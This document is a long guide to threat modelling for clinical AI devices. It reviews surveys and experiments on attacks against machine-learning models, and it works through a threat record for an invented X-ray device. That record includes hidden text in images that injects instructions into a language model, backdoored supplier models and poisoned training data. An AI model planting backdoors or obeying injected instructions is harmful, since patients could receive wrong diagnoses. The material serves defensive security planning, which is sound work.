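| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and a way to send inputs | 4.7% |
| White-box evasion | Weights and a way to send inputs | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | A way to send inputs | 34.6% |
| Model extraction | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
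| Attribute inference | Weights | 4.8% |

About 72% of respondents said that third parties could not access their training data, and 76% said the same of the model itself. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because the totals include the quarter of respondents who skipped at least one of the main questions about access.

Grosse and colleagues conclude that all six attacks are possible in practice but that research often overstates what the attacker can do. Of 16 poisoning papers in a review they used, 13 assume the attacker can alter 10% to 30% of the training data, and the other three assume more. Few respondents took a share of that size from public sources, as they tended to use either a lot of public data or none.

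This isn't a good reason to exclude poisoning, because the doctored images in Abtahi and colleagues' lung cancer scenario made up only 0.025% of the training set. Also, about 17% of the respondents who said that third parties could not reach their training data took more than half of it from public sources, where a stranger might tamper with it before the company downloads it. Nearly half of all respondents fine-tuned models from outside suppliers, so an attacker could plant a backdoor without touching the company's own data.

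Query limits tended towards extremes:

| Queries a third party could make | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.6% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

Most of the black-box evasion attacks in the comparison needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and few systems had a limit in that range. Grosse and colleagues therefore want researchers to study attacks that need fewer than 100. For a defender, the systems with no limit are the more urgent problem. On these figures, an attack that needs 100 queries could be run against about 29% of the systems, and one that needs 100,000 could still be run against about 17%. Setting a limit is easy, but Grosse and colleagues warn against basing a security assessment on a setting that can change. If CathEF's developer excludes extraction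 because of a query limit, it should record who can raise that limit.

The respondents could report only the access they knew about. An intruder who copied CathEF's weights from a hospital server would not appear in the 4.1% for white-box evasion, so that figure does not measure the chance of such an attack. The researchers also recruited through personal contacts, LinkedIn and online communities, and more than three quarters of the respondents' companies had their headquarters in Europe or North America. A developer can use the survey to see which kinds of access are common, but still has to check what access its own product allows.

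Respondents who knew more about AI security did not report measurably tighter access. Grosse and colleagues suggest that access may depend on the business model or the application instead. If so, whoever plans to sell CathEF as an online service may be the person to ask about its future access.

### Attacks that practitioners report and fear

An earlier survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems, and 24 (17.3%) said yes.

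That percentage overstates the number of attacks on models, because only five of the 24 described one. Four described ordinary intrusions, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, six described data breaches, and nine gave too little detail to classify. Two of the five attacks on models were image errors in self-driving cars, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. Excluding the data breaches, between three and 14 people had recognised an attack on a model, or 2% to 10% of the sample.

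In the most detailed case, a partner company's staff labelled training data. They felt threatened by automation and would "either stall or sabotage the labeling effort". A threat model that excluded poisoning because strangers could not access the data would have missed this threat.

Before naming any attacks, the researchers asked what security problems worried people most. The answers included 35 mentions of ordinary security problems and 21 of attacks on machine learning. Another 52 mentions concerned data, and many of these were too vague to interpret. Poisoning came up seven times, evasion three times and model extraction once.

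The researchers then described several attacks and asked why each was or wasn't relevant. These were the main reasons for dismissing two of them:

| Reason | Poisoning | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker can't reach the data | 14 | 11 |
| It doesn't apply to this use | 9 | 10 |
| Nobody would have the motive | 8 | 7 |
| A measure is already in place, including people who check the data | 10 | 4 |
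| It is too hard to do | 3 | 3 |

The first reason is the strongest, if somebody has checked it. One respondent thought poisoning very unlikely because the training data came from the company's own clinical studies. That keeps strangers out, but a research coordinator on one of those studies would have the same access that Abtahi and colleagues gave their hypothetical insider. The third reason is weaker because it depends on a guess about what people want. A team that had never considered insurance payments for defibrillators could think that nobody would bother to falsify an ejection fraction.

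Some respondents excluded an attack because they misunderstood it. In five replies about evasion, respondents argued that their training data was safe, although evasion doesn't alter it. Respondents who said they knew about attacks on machine learning rated them as more relevant and had more measures in place. The survey doesn't show whether knowledge made them more careful or worry led them to learn more.

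Neither survey can show how many attacks went unnoticed. Respondents to the later one rated how likely they would be to notice an attack, but their answers spread so evenly around the middle of the scale that the researchers couldn't use them.

### Language models and agents

Most of this evidence was collected before companies widely built products on language models. Thompson and colleagues finished their interviews in July 2023, and the survey of 271 practitioners left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT.

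*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies a small company whose software uses language models to read customers' emails and PDF attachments and to write market reports. The researchers applied three threat modelling methods to the system, then asked seven of its developers to rate the results. The developers found the results on prompt injection, data poisoning and leaks of sensitive information the most valuable. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said of leaks through cloud services, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own".

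This developer worked on a system that reads files from strangers. A team that adds MedGemma to a hospital's image archive could easily have the same blind spot.

None of the three methods identified supply chain weaknesses, although the company depends on an outside supplier's model. They also missed excessive agency, which means letting a model take actions with too little human oversight. That gap would be serious for an agent that can order tests or send records. The ratings are first impressions, since they came from only seven developers at one company, who read a report instead of using the methods themselves. The results are still a good reason to check a method's output against a separate list of attacks.

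Security staff may not have risks specific to language models in mind. Researchers allowed for this in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) when they interviewed people who monitor organisations for attacks. They first let participants raise their own concerns, then showed them five such risks.

### Who should be in the room

None of the 12 device experts had medical training, and Thompson and colleagues learned that clinicians rarely take part in developing devices, let alone in threat modelling. Yet many of the experts set priorities by clinical workflow. A cardiologist could tell the CathEF team which errors a doctor would spot and which could change a treatment. A security engineer probably couldn't answer those questions alone, though no study here tested whether adding a clinician improves the threat model.

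The team also needs someone who trained the model, because a security specialist may not think of evasion or poisoning. People who build models may likewise lack security knowledge. In the survey of 139 practitioners, 82% reported knowledge of machine learning but only about a third reported knowledge of security.

A hospital engineer can correct assumptions about where the product will run. "When you've seen one hospital, you've seen one hospital," one of the device experts said. Another expert had clients with so little internet access that technicians installed updates from a USB stick. If CathEF checks signatures only on updates it downloads, it would miss a file substituted on the stick.

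Contributors to a threat model don't all have to attend the same meeting. For *Threat Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems in Practice*, Jamil, ben Othmane and Valani (2021) interviewed 11 experts on systems that control physical equipment, such as vehicles. The experts' security teams typically did the analysis and interviewed architects, developers and others as needed.

The wording of the questions matters in such interviews. Usman, Zou and Zappala (2025), in *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice*, spoke to 23 researchers who study threats to people instead of systems. One had asked participants what privacy meant to them and got almost no answer, even though they had just spent half an hour describing behaviour tied to privacy. A cardiologist might likewise have little to say about "threats to CathEF" but plenty about the last time an estimate looked wrong and what happened next.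 People can also be unaware of a threat. Some participants in another project didn't know their smart televisions were connected to the internet. A clinician's account should therefore supplement the technical analysis.

### Exclusions that come from a deadline

Some of the experts Jamil and colleagues interviewed complained of a "publish now and fix later" culture, in which teams sometimes consider only threats linked to publicly known attacks. For a clinical model, this practice could leave evasion and poisoning out of the analysis. Some experts also said they updated threat models only as a formality, to move a system to its next phase.

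A team may mark a threat "unlikely" or "not for this release" only because it ran out of time to analyse it. To check, the team can ask what would bring the threat back into scope. If the answer is "another week", the team should record the threat as not yet analysed rather than excluded, with a date and the name of the person who will do the work.

Teams may hesitate to write that in a document for a regulator, and a reviewer who punishes an admitted gap more than a weak excuse will encourage weak excuses. A colleague could catch some of these excuses before submission, but most of the experts in Jamil and colleagues' study had no formal way to check the quality of a threat model. One said quality depended on "the expert, nothing else".

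## Experiments on threat-modelling methods and tools

A team that has no formal check on its threat model can't tell how many threats it missed. Researchers have tried to find out by giving several teams the same system and marking their lists, much as a teacher marks an exam. They use two scores:

precision = real threats listed / all threats listed

recall = real threats listed / all real threats

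Suppose CathEF faces 20 real threats, and a team lists ten, of which eight are real. The list's precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. A reviewer can check precision by questioning each entry in the document. Recall is much harder to check because it depends on the 12 threats that aren't in the document.

To measure recall, somebody has to write a reference list of all the real threats, and that list may have gaps too. If CathEF faces 30 threats and the reference contains only 20, the team's true recall is 27%. The marker may also count a real threat as wrong because it isn't on the list.

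### What students missed with STRIDE

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) measured both scores for 57 master's students, who worked in 14 teams over three years. The students used STRIDE to analyse a system for publishing digital newspapers. In the first two years, ten teams spent an average of 25 hours each on the task. Their average precision was 81%, but their average recall was 36%, so they missed nearly two thirds of the threats on the reference list.

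Three of those ten teams show how little one score says about the other:

| Team | Real threats found | Real threats missed | Wrong entries | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 44 | 1 | 94% | 27% |
| 9 | 53 | 2 | 15 | 78% | 96% |
| 10 | 8 | 52 | 7 | 53% | 13% |

A reviewer would probably like Team 8's list best, since it has just one wrong entry. Team 9 had more wrong entries than any other team but missed almost nothing. Without Team 9, the average recall would have been 29%.

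The students were largely unaware of how many threats they had missed. Most rated the steps of the method as easy or of normal difficulty, and teams that spent longer didn't find more real threats. Teams that rated finding threats as harder tended to find more, perhaps because they understood the task better. A developer's confidence in a threat model is therefore poor evidence that it is complete.

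Scandariato and colleagues found no particular threat that everyone forgot. They thought the students were overwhelmed by the number of possibilities, especially for denial of service, where teams missed almost three times as many threats as they found. In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the system with logins and access rules. These teams drew much larger diagrams, and their precision and recall were slightly lower, at 76% and 31%.

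The reference list came from a catalogue of example threats published with STRIDE. Two experts decided which examples applied to the system, and a student's threat counted as correct only if it matched one of those examples. A student who thought of a real threat outside the catalogue would have received no credit for it.

The recall figure also depends on how the experts counted threats. They counted each kind of threat once, which gave about 60 per team. If they had counted each kind separately for every part of the diagram, the average would have been 214, and recall for the same lists would have been about 10%. That would have been unfair to the students, because their instructors had endorsed giving one example of each kind. Still, a recall figure is hard to interpret without the counting rule.

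Professionals might do better than students, but these students had several lectures on the subject. Most practitioners at Microsoft had two hours of training or less, according to a Microsoft report that Scandariato and colleagues cite.

### Comparing ways to search the diagram

STRIDE users can examine each part of a diagram separately or in pairs that exchange data. *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018) tested both approaches on a home monitoring system with 110 students in 27 teams. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the experiment with 45 students in 22 teams.

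| Trial | Teams | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuma and Scandariato, separate parts | 14 | 62% | 62% |
| Tuma and Scandariato, pairs | 13 | 58% | 49% |
| Mbaka and Tuma, separate parts | 12 | 40% | Not measured |
| Mbaka and Tuma, pairs | 10 | 43% | Not measured |

The 2018 trial found a statistically significant difference in recall but not in precision. Mbaka and Tuma chose not to count missed threats, so their replication can't confirm the advantage in recall, the only clear one in the original trial. They also couldn't show that the two approaches were equally precise, because the results varied too much between teams.

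They also marked strictly, counting an entry without a description or a stated assumption as wrong, although the task made assumptions optional. One team had 63 wrong entries and seven correct ones. The low precision may partly reflect poor documentation, though unexplained entries are also of little use to a reviewer.

The 62% recall doesn't show that teams had improved since the 2015 study, because the system, the time allowed and the reference list all differed. Tuma and Scandariato made a separate reference list for each team from that team's own diagram, so threats to a component the team forgot to draw probably didn't count as missed.

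Recall also treats every threat as equally important. In a study of 15 professionals at two automotive organisations, Tuma and colleagues compared ordinary STRIDE with a version that considers risk from the start. Teams that considered risk early found twice as many high-priority threats. Teams using ordinary STRIDE found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished sooner. Each organisation had only two teams, so differences between individuals could explain much of the result. Still, for a clinical model, it makes sense to look first for attacks that could change a patient's treatment, even if the final list is shorter.

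### Parts that nobody draws

*Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (Liebl, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a better diagram helps people find more threats. Twenty-six students analysed a wearable robot that acts as a voice assistant and monitors the wearer's health. One group used an ordinary data flow diagram. The other used a version with two extra symbols, one for physical parts such as microphones and batteries, and one for interfaces such as USB and Bluetooth.

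Students with the extra symbols found an average of 49.9 relevant attack scenarios, compared with 27.3 for the other group. Liebl and colleagues counted a scenario as relevant if it was probably correct and more detailed than a bare STRIDE category. About 28 of the first group's scenarios came from the ordinary symbols, so nearly all of the gain came from the extra ones.

The drawings suggest why. Of the students given the new symbols, 86% drew the battery and 86% drew JTAG, an interface for debugging devices. In the other group, nobody drew the battery and 8% drew JTAG.

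Liebl and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in their comparison. The new symbols came with a list of ready-made items for students to pick from, including a microphone and a JTAG interface, and this list might have helped as much as the symbols did. The researchers also had no reference list of all the threats, so they couldn't measure recall.

A list of parts may be the more useful idea for a developer of clinical AI. CathEF's team could keep a standard list that includes the training data, the weights file, the update server and the log of clinicians' corrections, and check every diagram against it. This experiment did not test such a list for AI, but trying one would take very little effort.

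### Threat modelling at New York City Cyber Command

Student trials can't show whether a threat model leads an organisation to do anything useful. For *The Battle for New York* (2018), Stevens, Votipka and colleagues introduced threat modelling at the office that defends New York City's government against cyber attacks. They taught 25 of the office's 67 employees a method called Center of Gravity, which comes from military planning. Each employee identified the asset their work most depended on, what that asset needed to function, and how an attacker could take those things away.

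After an hour of training, employees took an average of 37 minutes to apply the method to their own jobs and write a plan. Two of the office's leaders then accepted 23 of the 25 threat descriptions, although they rated ten of those only "somewhat likely" to be accurate. The researchers included a fake entry to check that the leaders were paying attention, and both leaders rejected it.

The employees proposed 147 measures. They described 33% as new, 31% as improvements to existing measures and the rest as already in place. Over the next 120 days, measures from the exercise blocked 541 intrusion attempts, stopped attackers from taking over five privileged accounts, and led to the repair of three vulnerabilities in public web servers.

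This is better evidence of practical benefit than any of the student trials offer. The office put the new measures in places it hadn't been watching, so older measures probably wouldn't have stopped the same attempts. But there was no comparison group, and employees might have found the same gaps by discussing weak points for two hours without any particular method. The leaders also judged only what the employees had written, which is closer to checking precision than recall. Nobody can tell from the 541 blocked attempts how many threats the employees overlooked.

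### Expert estimates of likelihood

After listing the threats, a team has to decide which to deal with first, and many methods rank them by multiplying likelihood by severity. *A New Methodology for Information Security Risk Assessment for Medical Devices* (Mahler, Elovici and Shahar, 2020) applies this approach to 23 possible attacks on scanners and other imaging devices. Fifteen were already known, and the researchers found the other eight with the help of their own diagrams. In one of these, the attacker parks a truck containing a strong antenna next to an MRI room to disrupt the scan.

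Four heads of security at large health organisations estimated how likely the attacks were, and four radiologists rated their severity from zero to five. Ransomware ranked as the greatest risk, followed by attaching images to the wrong patient and altering the images. The radiologists gave altered images an average severity of 4.5, which supports treating image correctness as an important asset for a model like CathEF.

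The security experts rated the likelihood of each attack directly. They also rated nine general patterns of attack, such as targeted malware. Mahler and colleagues averaged the ratings of the patterns that each attack used, and report that these averages correlated strongly with each expert's direct ratings. The experts' average direct rating correlated less strongly with their individual ratings.

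A high correlation means that the two sets of estimates ranked the attacks in a similar order. However, the estimates based on patterns were on average 0.13 higher than the direct ones, on a scale from zero to one, and the researchers subtracted this difference before calculating risk. Because of this difference, a hospital that excluded every attack below a fixed likelihood could get a different scope just by asking its experts the question another way.

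Averaging the patterns' likelihoods can also mislead when an attack needs all of the patterns. Suppose an attacker has to plant malware, with a likelihood of 0.9, and then alter a protected file, with a likelihood of 0.3. The average is 0.6, but the whole attack can't be more likely than its least likely step, so its likelihood is at most 0.3.

Even perfect agreement among four experts wouldn't show that they were right. They may have read the same news about ransomware, and there were no reliable counts of real attacks on scanners to check their estimates against. A team could use the ratings to decide which attacks to examine first, but they are a weak basis for leaving an attack out of the threat model.

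### AI tools that write or check threat models

Software was producing lists of threats before language models could. According to Scandariato and colleagues, an early Microsoft tool generated a very long list from a diagram, and the user had to remove the entries that didn't apply. A language model could in principle also read the design documents and suggest threats specific to the product. *PriMod4AI* (2026) describes a tool of this kind for privacy threats to AI systems, and cites others for banking software and for products that include a language model.

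A buyer should ask how the maker of a threat-modelling tool based on a language model measured its recall. If the maker compared the tool's output with a published catalogue of threats, the model may have seen that catalogue in training, and a high score might show only that the model had memorised it. A fairer test would use a new system whose threats several experts had listed independently. The maker should also report how many of the tool's entries were wrong, because a tool that lists every conceivable threat would have excellent recall but leave the team with hundreds of entries to remove.

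Related work suggests checking whether models miss information stated in their source text. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) tested models on reports about attackers, which is a different task from analysing a product. The models found between 87% and 90% of the software vulnerabilities named in the reports.

The models did much worse when they had to supply the vulnerabilities that a particular group of attackers had used. Precision was between 10% and 21%, and recall was no higher than 17%. Extra training on examples reduced both scores to zero for one model. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, so current models may do far better. A team should still look up any vulnerability that a model cites, because an invented one can look just like a real one.

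AI agents have done well at the narrower task of carrying out tests that somebody else has specified. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (July 2026), three models audited systems that predict breast cancer or death in intensive care. Each agent received a trained model, patient data and written instructions for four tests. Two tests tried to change the model's answer, one tried membership inference, and the fourth checked calibration, meaning whether events that the model rates as 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The agent had to write the code itself and combine the results into a security score.

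The scoring compared each agent's answers with reference values the researcher had calculated beforehand. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 succeeded in all 18 of their runs, while GPT-4o succeeded in 11 of 18. GPT-4o's failures included stopping before writing the report, making an arithmetic error and submitting an empty file.

In these failures, the agents either didn't finish or miscalculated. They didn't have to decide what to test, so a perfect result wouldn't show whether they would have thought of poisoning, a substituted weights file or a forged report in the archive. A hospital that mistook the audit for a threat model could get a good security score without having addressed any of these three attacks.

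Within those limits, the audits look useful because they are cheap. Claude's 18 runs cost $12 in total, or about 67 cents each, so a developer could repeat the specified tests after every retraining, when earlier results may no longer hold. CathEF would need different tests because it reads video and returns a number, and somebody would have to work out the reference values.

### What a blank row can mean

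The STRIDE table for CathEF has 43 rows, each pairing a part of the diagram with a type of threat. If 20 of them contain a real threat, and the team performs like the average student team in the first two years of the 2015 study, it would find about seven of the 20 and add about two wrong entries. Of the 34 rows it left blank, 13 (38%) would contain a real threat.

The 20 is made up, and a professional team might do much better. But the example shows why a reviewer shouldn't assume that a blank row means "no threat". It could also mean that nobody thought of one, or that somebody dismissed one without recording it. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, note that analysts usually leave their assumptions unstated. If an engineer skipped "spoofing of the scanner" because the hospital network seemed safe, a reviewer who sees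 only the blank row can't challenge that decision.

A second team makes it possible to estimate roughly how many threats have been missed, even without a reference list. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. Suppose one team finds 12 real threats to CathEF and another, working separately, finds 10, with six in common. The first team found six of the second team's 10, so its recall may be about 60%. That suggests a total of about 20 threats (12 divided by 0.6). Together the teams found 16, which leaves about four that neither found.

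This estimate is probably too optimistic because it assumes that the teams' oversights are unrelated. Two teams of network engineers might both overlook data poisoning, agree closely, and conclude that they had missed very little. A second team with different knowledge would be better, such as one that includes a cardiologist and someone who trained the model.

A team could fill in all 43 rows correctly and still miss threats that have no row, such as the subtly altered angiogram from an outside clinic.

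## A worked scope statement and coverage record

A coverage record lists a decision, a reason and an owner for each threat the team has thought of, including those it leaves out of scope, so that none of these threats has an ambiguous blank row.

The example below is for Tarn, an invented device that flags urgent chest X-rays and uses a language model to draft the report. Its test results and staff are also invented, so they illustrate how to write an entry and aren't evidence about any real product.

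### The scope statement

Tarn runs on a server inside the hospital and collects each new chest X-ray from the picture archive. A flagging model checks the X-ray for a collapsed lung, and if it finds one, Tarn moves the X-ray to the top of the radiologist's list. A language model from an outside supplier drafts a report from the image, and the radiologist corrects and signs the draft.

The scope statement for release 3 reads:

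- Intended use: Tarn sorts adult chest X-rays by urgency and drafts reports for a radiologist to check.
- System boundary: the Tarn server, both models, the connections to the archive and the viewer, the update server, and the developer's training data and build system. The scanners and the archive are outside the boundary, so Tarn treats whatever they send as untrusted.
- Assumption A: a radiologist reads every X-ray within 24 hours, whether or not Tarn flags it.
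- Assumption B: nobody can forge the developer's digital signatures or the hospital's certificates.
- Assumption C: the developer's signing key stays in a locked hardware module, and two employees approve each use.
- Attackers: staff at outside clinics that send X-rays on disc, intruders on the hospital network, extortion gangs, insiders at hospitals that supply training images, and anyone who has compromised a supplier. All of them may have the flagging model's weights, because every customer hospital holds a copy.
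- Exclusions: harmful actions by the language model, because it can only return text; poisoning through clinicians' corrections, because release 3 does not collect them; and copying the flagging model to practise evasion, because the evasion test already gives the attacker the weights.

In the statement, Tarn's developer asks the hospital to issue a certificate to each machine that sends images and to cancel the certificate if the machine goes missing. The statement does not require the hospital to put Tarn on a "secure network". MITRE and MDIC single out that requirement as a way of handing every threat to the hospital without telling it what to defend against.

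Assumption A is about people, but several entries in the record depend on it because it limits how long a missed emergency can wait.

### The twelve threats

The record is too wide for one table, so the first table gives the threats and the decisions, and the second gives the response to each threat. Each threat has the same number in both tables. The team can also use these numbers in its diagrams and test reports, which gives a reviewer the traceability the FDA asks for.

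| No. | Threat | Entry point | Attacker | Patient harm | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Substituted weights file | Update server or Tarn server | Intruder at the developer or the hospital | Missed emergencies at every hospital that installs the file | In: one file affects many patients |
| 2 | False X-ray under a real patient's name | Connection from the archive | Intruder on the hospital network | Treatment for the wrong condition | In: DICOM names are easy to fake |
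| 3 | X-ray altered to hide a collapsed lung from the flagging model | Disc from an outside clinic | Clinic employee with the weights | Emergency waits in the ordinary queue | In: hospitals accept these discs |
| 4 | Hidden text telling the language model to report clear lungs | Disc from an outside clinic | Clinic employee | Wrong draft misleads the radiologist | In: needs no knowledge of the model |
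| 5 | Flag or draft changed after Tarn produces it | Connection to the archive | Intruder on the hospital network | Delay or wrong treatment | In: easier than fooling the model |
| 6 | Tarn server put out of action | Hospital network | Extortion gang | Emergencies wait in the ordinary queue | In: hospitals often suffer such attacks |
| 7 | Doctored X-rays in the training data | Transfer from a partner hospital | Insider at that hospital | Missed emergencies at every hospital | In: a few hundred images may be enough |
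| 8 | Backdoor in the language model | Supplier's weights file | Someone who has compromised the supplier | Wrong drafts when the trigger appears | In: the developer cannot inspect the supplier's training |
| 9 | Malicious code in an open-source library | Developer's build system | Whoever controls the library | Could cause any harm in this table | In: Tarn uses dozens of libraries |
| 10 | Hidden text making the language model send out records or order tests | Disc from an outside clinic | Clinic employee | Loss of privacy, needless tests | Out: the model can only return text |
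| 11 | Poisoning through clinicians' corrections | Radiologist's viewer | Hospital employee | Missed emergencies in later releases | Out: release 3 does not collect corrections |
| 12 | Flagging model copied to practise threat 3 | Hospital's Tarn login | Hospital employee | Same as threat 3 | Out: threat 3 already assumes the attacker has the weights |

The evidence column below uses the earlier ranking, from proof down to no evidence.

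| No. | Measure | Evidence | Residual risk | Owner | Reopens when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tarn checks a digital signature whenever it loads the weights | Adaptive test: outside testers found one way in, which the team closed | Stolen key or forged signature | Release manager | The signing method changes or comes into doubt |
| 2 | Tarn accepts images only with a certified sender's signature | Adaptive test: no false image accepted in four days | Intruder who controls a certified machine | Hospital network engineer | The hospital adds a machine, or certificates come into doubt |
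| 3 | Adversarial training, and a radiologist reads every X-ray | Fixed test: 62 of 200 altered X-rays still went unflagged | Emergency waits up to 24 hours | Imaging lead | The team retrains the model |
| 4 | Tarn blanks out text in the image before drafting | Adaptive test: 12 of 400 attacks worked | Radiologist accepts a wrong draft | Language model lead | The model or its inputs change |
| 5 | Viewer checks a signature on each result | Fixed test: 50 of 50 altered results raised a warning | Intruder who controls the viewer | Integration engineer | The viewer changes, or signatures come into doubt |
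| 6 | List returns to order of arrival and staff get an alert | Fixed test: drills at two hospitals | Slower care until Tarn is back | Hospital IT manager | The list software changes |
| 7 | Provenance records, and a second radiologist checks 1% of images | Design argument | Doctored images pass the check | Data manager | The team retrains or adds a data supplier |
| 8 | Developer compares the file's hash with the supplier's | Design argument | Backdoor planted before the supplier made the hash | Language model lead | The supplier updates the model or reports a breach |
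| 9 | Developer uses fixed library versions and follows security warnings | Design argument | Malicious code that nobody has reported | Build engineer | A library changes or a warning appears |
| 10 | The design itself | Design review | None known while the design holds | Language model lead | The model gains a tool, or other software acts on its drafts |
| 11 | The design itself | Design review | None known while the design holds | Data manager | The developer starts collecting corrections |
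| 12 | Same as threat 3 | Same as threat 3 | Commercial loss from copying | Product manager | The test for threat 3 stops assuming access to the weights |

### Three entries in full

Threat 1 has the strongest support. According to the full entry, Tarn checks an ECDSA signature, a common type of digital signature, over the weights and the release number. The vaguer "Tarn validates the file" could also describe a CRC32 check, which can reveal accidental damage but offers no security, since an attacker can recalculate the checksum. MITRE and MDIC use CRC32 as their example when they criticise diagrams that use words such as "encrypting" and "validating" without explaining the method.

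The outside testers had five days and the source code. They found only one way in, on the second day, when they got Tarn to load release 1, which had a known flaw but a genuine signature. The developer then added the release number to the signed data and made Tarn reject anything older than the installed version.

The entry records the failure as well as the fix, because a reader who saw only "passed" would not know what the testers had tried. Nobody in this test had the signing key or could forge a signature, so both cases remain listed under residual risk.

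Threat 7 has a measure that nobody has tested. Suppose an insider at a partner hospital adds 250 subtly doctored X-rays to the training data. The second radiologist checks a random 1% of all images, so the chance that the sample includes at least one doctored image is:

1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

That sounds reassuring, but the radiologist also has to notice that something is wrong. If a doctored image in the sample has only a one in ten chance of being spotted, the chance of catching any of the 250 falls to:

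1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

The "one in ten" is a guess, so neither percentage belongs in the evidence field. To test the measure, a colleague could slip 250 doctored images into a copy of the training data, see how many the checkers find, and train a model on the remaining data to see what damage the missed images do. The team has planned this test for March. A planned test isn't evidence, so for now the team marks the entry "design argument", and the developer's medical director has signed to accept the risk until the test is done.

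Threat 10 is out of scope. An attacker might hide text in an X-ray instructing the language model to email a patient's record to a stranger, but the model has no email, network connection or way to place an order. It receives one image and returns text. A reviewer can check this against the architecture, so the exclusion doesn't depend on guessing what attackers will do.

The same hidden text could still produce a false report, so threat 4 is in scope. The exclusion could also stop being valid without any change to Tarn. If the hospital later installs a scheduling program that reads draft reports and books scans, text that Tarn passes on could cause an action. The reopening event therefore covers other software as well as new tools.

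### Why a coverage percentage misleads

The team has tested its measures against six of the nine threats in scope, so it could report coverage of 67%. It could also change that figure without touching the product:

| Change to the record | Tested threats | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 9 | 67% |
| Merge threats 7, 8 and 9 into "supply chain tampering" | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| Move threats 7, 8 and 9 out of scope | 6 of 6 | 100% |
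| Add the theft of stored X-rays as an untested threat | 6 of 10 | 60% |

Only the last change improves the record, because the theft of X-rays is missing from the twelve. Tarn's server holds images with patients' names on them, and an analyst who applied STRIDE to the server would have found the threat under information disclosure. But the last change is also the only one that lowers the score, so a team that has to report a percentage has a reason not to make it.

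No rule gives the right number of rows. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a MITRE framework for securing AI systems, has four rows for supply chain tampering, one each for models, data, AI tools and the surrounding environment. Another team could reasonably use a single row for all four.

The percentage also counts every test as a success, so Threat 3 counts as fully covered even though 31% of the altered X-rays in the test went unflagged. It does not reflect how many people each threat could hurt, so one altered X-ray counts as much as tampered training data.

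A reviewer would learn more from a sentence such as "We have tested our measures against six of nine threats, but not against doctored training images, a backdoored language model or a malicious library." The reviewer can then ask about the three untested threats.

### Published formats

The MITRE and MDIC playbook also uses invented devices. The closest to Tarn is SNAP, a hospital scanner that sends its images to the picture archive and its results to the patient record. Its tables for SNAP number and describe 24 threats. For five of them, the playbook sets out ways to eliminate, reduce, accept or transfer the risk. One of the five is that someone might upload a forged scan to a patient's profile. In response, the manufacturer could require the scanner to prove its identity with a unique certificate, or ask the hospital to lock the room. It could also trust anything plugged into the port,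 but MITRE and MDIC strongly discourage this.

This layout shows the options a team considered, and Tarn's record would be better if it included the serious options its team rejected. SNAP's tables have no fields for test results or owners, but MITRE and MDIC wrote them for training and deliberately left them incomplete. Two of the threat numbers also refer to two threats each. Number 11 is both junk data that crashes a program and eavesdropping on a cable, so a test report that cited "threat 11" would be ambiguous. MITRE and MDIC's checklist includes a check that identifiers are consistent.

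They also suggest numbering the measures. In Tarn's record, digital signatures appear under threats 1, 2 and 5, so using the same number for them each time would help the team find every entry that depends on them.

Kressel and colleagues match threats to measures in a NIST security catalogue and mark 100 of the measures as potentially affected by AI. Their table has separate columns for the environment, the AI platform, the model and the data, which makes it useful for checking whether a team has protected only one part of the system. They are also frank in the residual risk column, noting for example that a poisoning attack may go undetected even with vigilant monitoring.

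Because the table is for AI systems in general, it can't give a product's attackers, patient harms or test results. A team that copies only its catalogue codes can also miss recommended measures. The row on model poisoning lists one code, SR-03, which concerns the supply chain, but the text beside it also recommends access limits and continual testing.

OpenClaw, an AI agent platform, has a public threat model based on MITRE ATLAS and data flow diagrams. It includes a table of which components the analysis covers, which marks users' devices as "partial". In another version of the document, the same table comes just before a statement that nothing is explicitly out of scope. A reader can't tell which part of those devices the analysis leaves out, or why.

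Apache Magpie, an AI tool for software projects, has a more useful list of exclusions. Its maintainers exclude changes that the AI merges without human approval because they deliberately never built that function, which a reader can check. They also exclude the language model provider's infrastructure because they treat it as a trusted component with its own threat model. That reason is weaker unless somebody has read the provider's threat model. If Tarn's developer had excluded threat 8 for the same reason, the backdoor would have disappeared from the list of untested threats.

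### From the record to an assurance case

The tables list threats one by one, but a reviewer has to decide whether the whole product is secure enough. An assurance case is a structured argument for that conclusion. It starts with a claim, states the conditions under which the claim holds, and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. Tarn's might begin like this:

- Top claim: Tarn release 3 is acceptably secure for sorting adult chest X-rays by urgency and drafting reports for a radiologist to check.
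- Scope condition: the claim applies at hospitals where Assumptions A, B and C hold, and against the attackers in the scope statement.
- Supporting claim 1: the remaining risk from each of threats 1 to 9 is acceptable. Evidence: the test reports and design arguments in the record, and the medical director's signed decisions.
- Supporting claim 2: the reasons for excluding threats 10 to 12 still hold. Evidence: the design review of release 3 and the test for threat 3.
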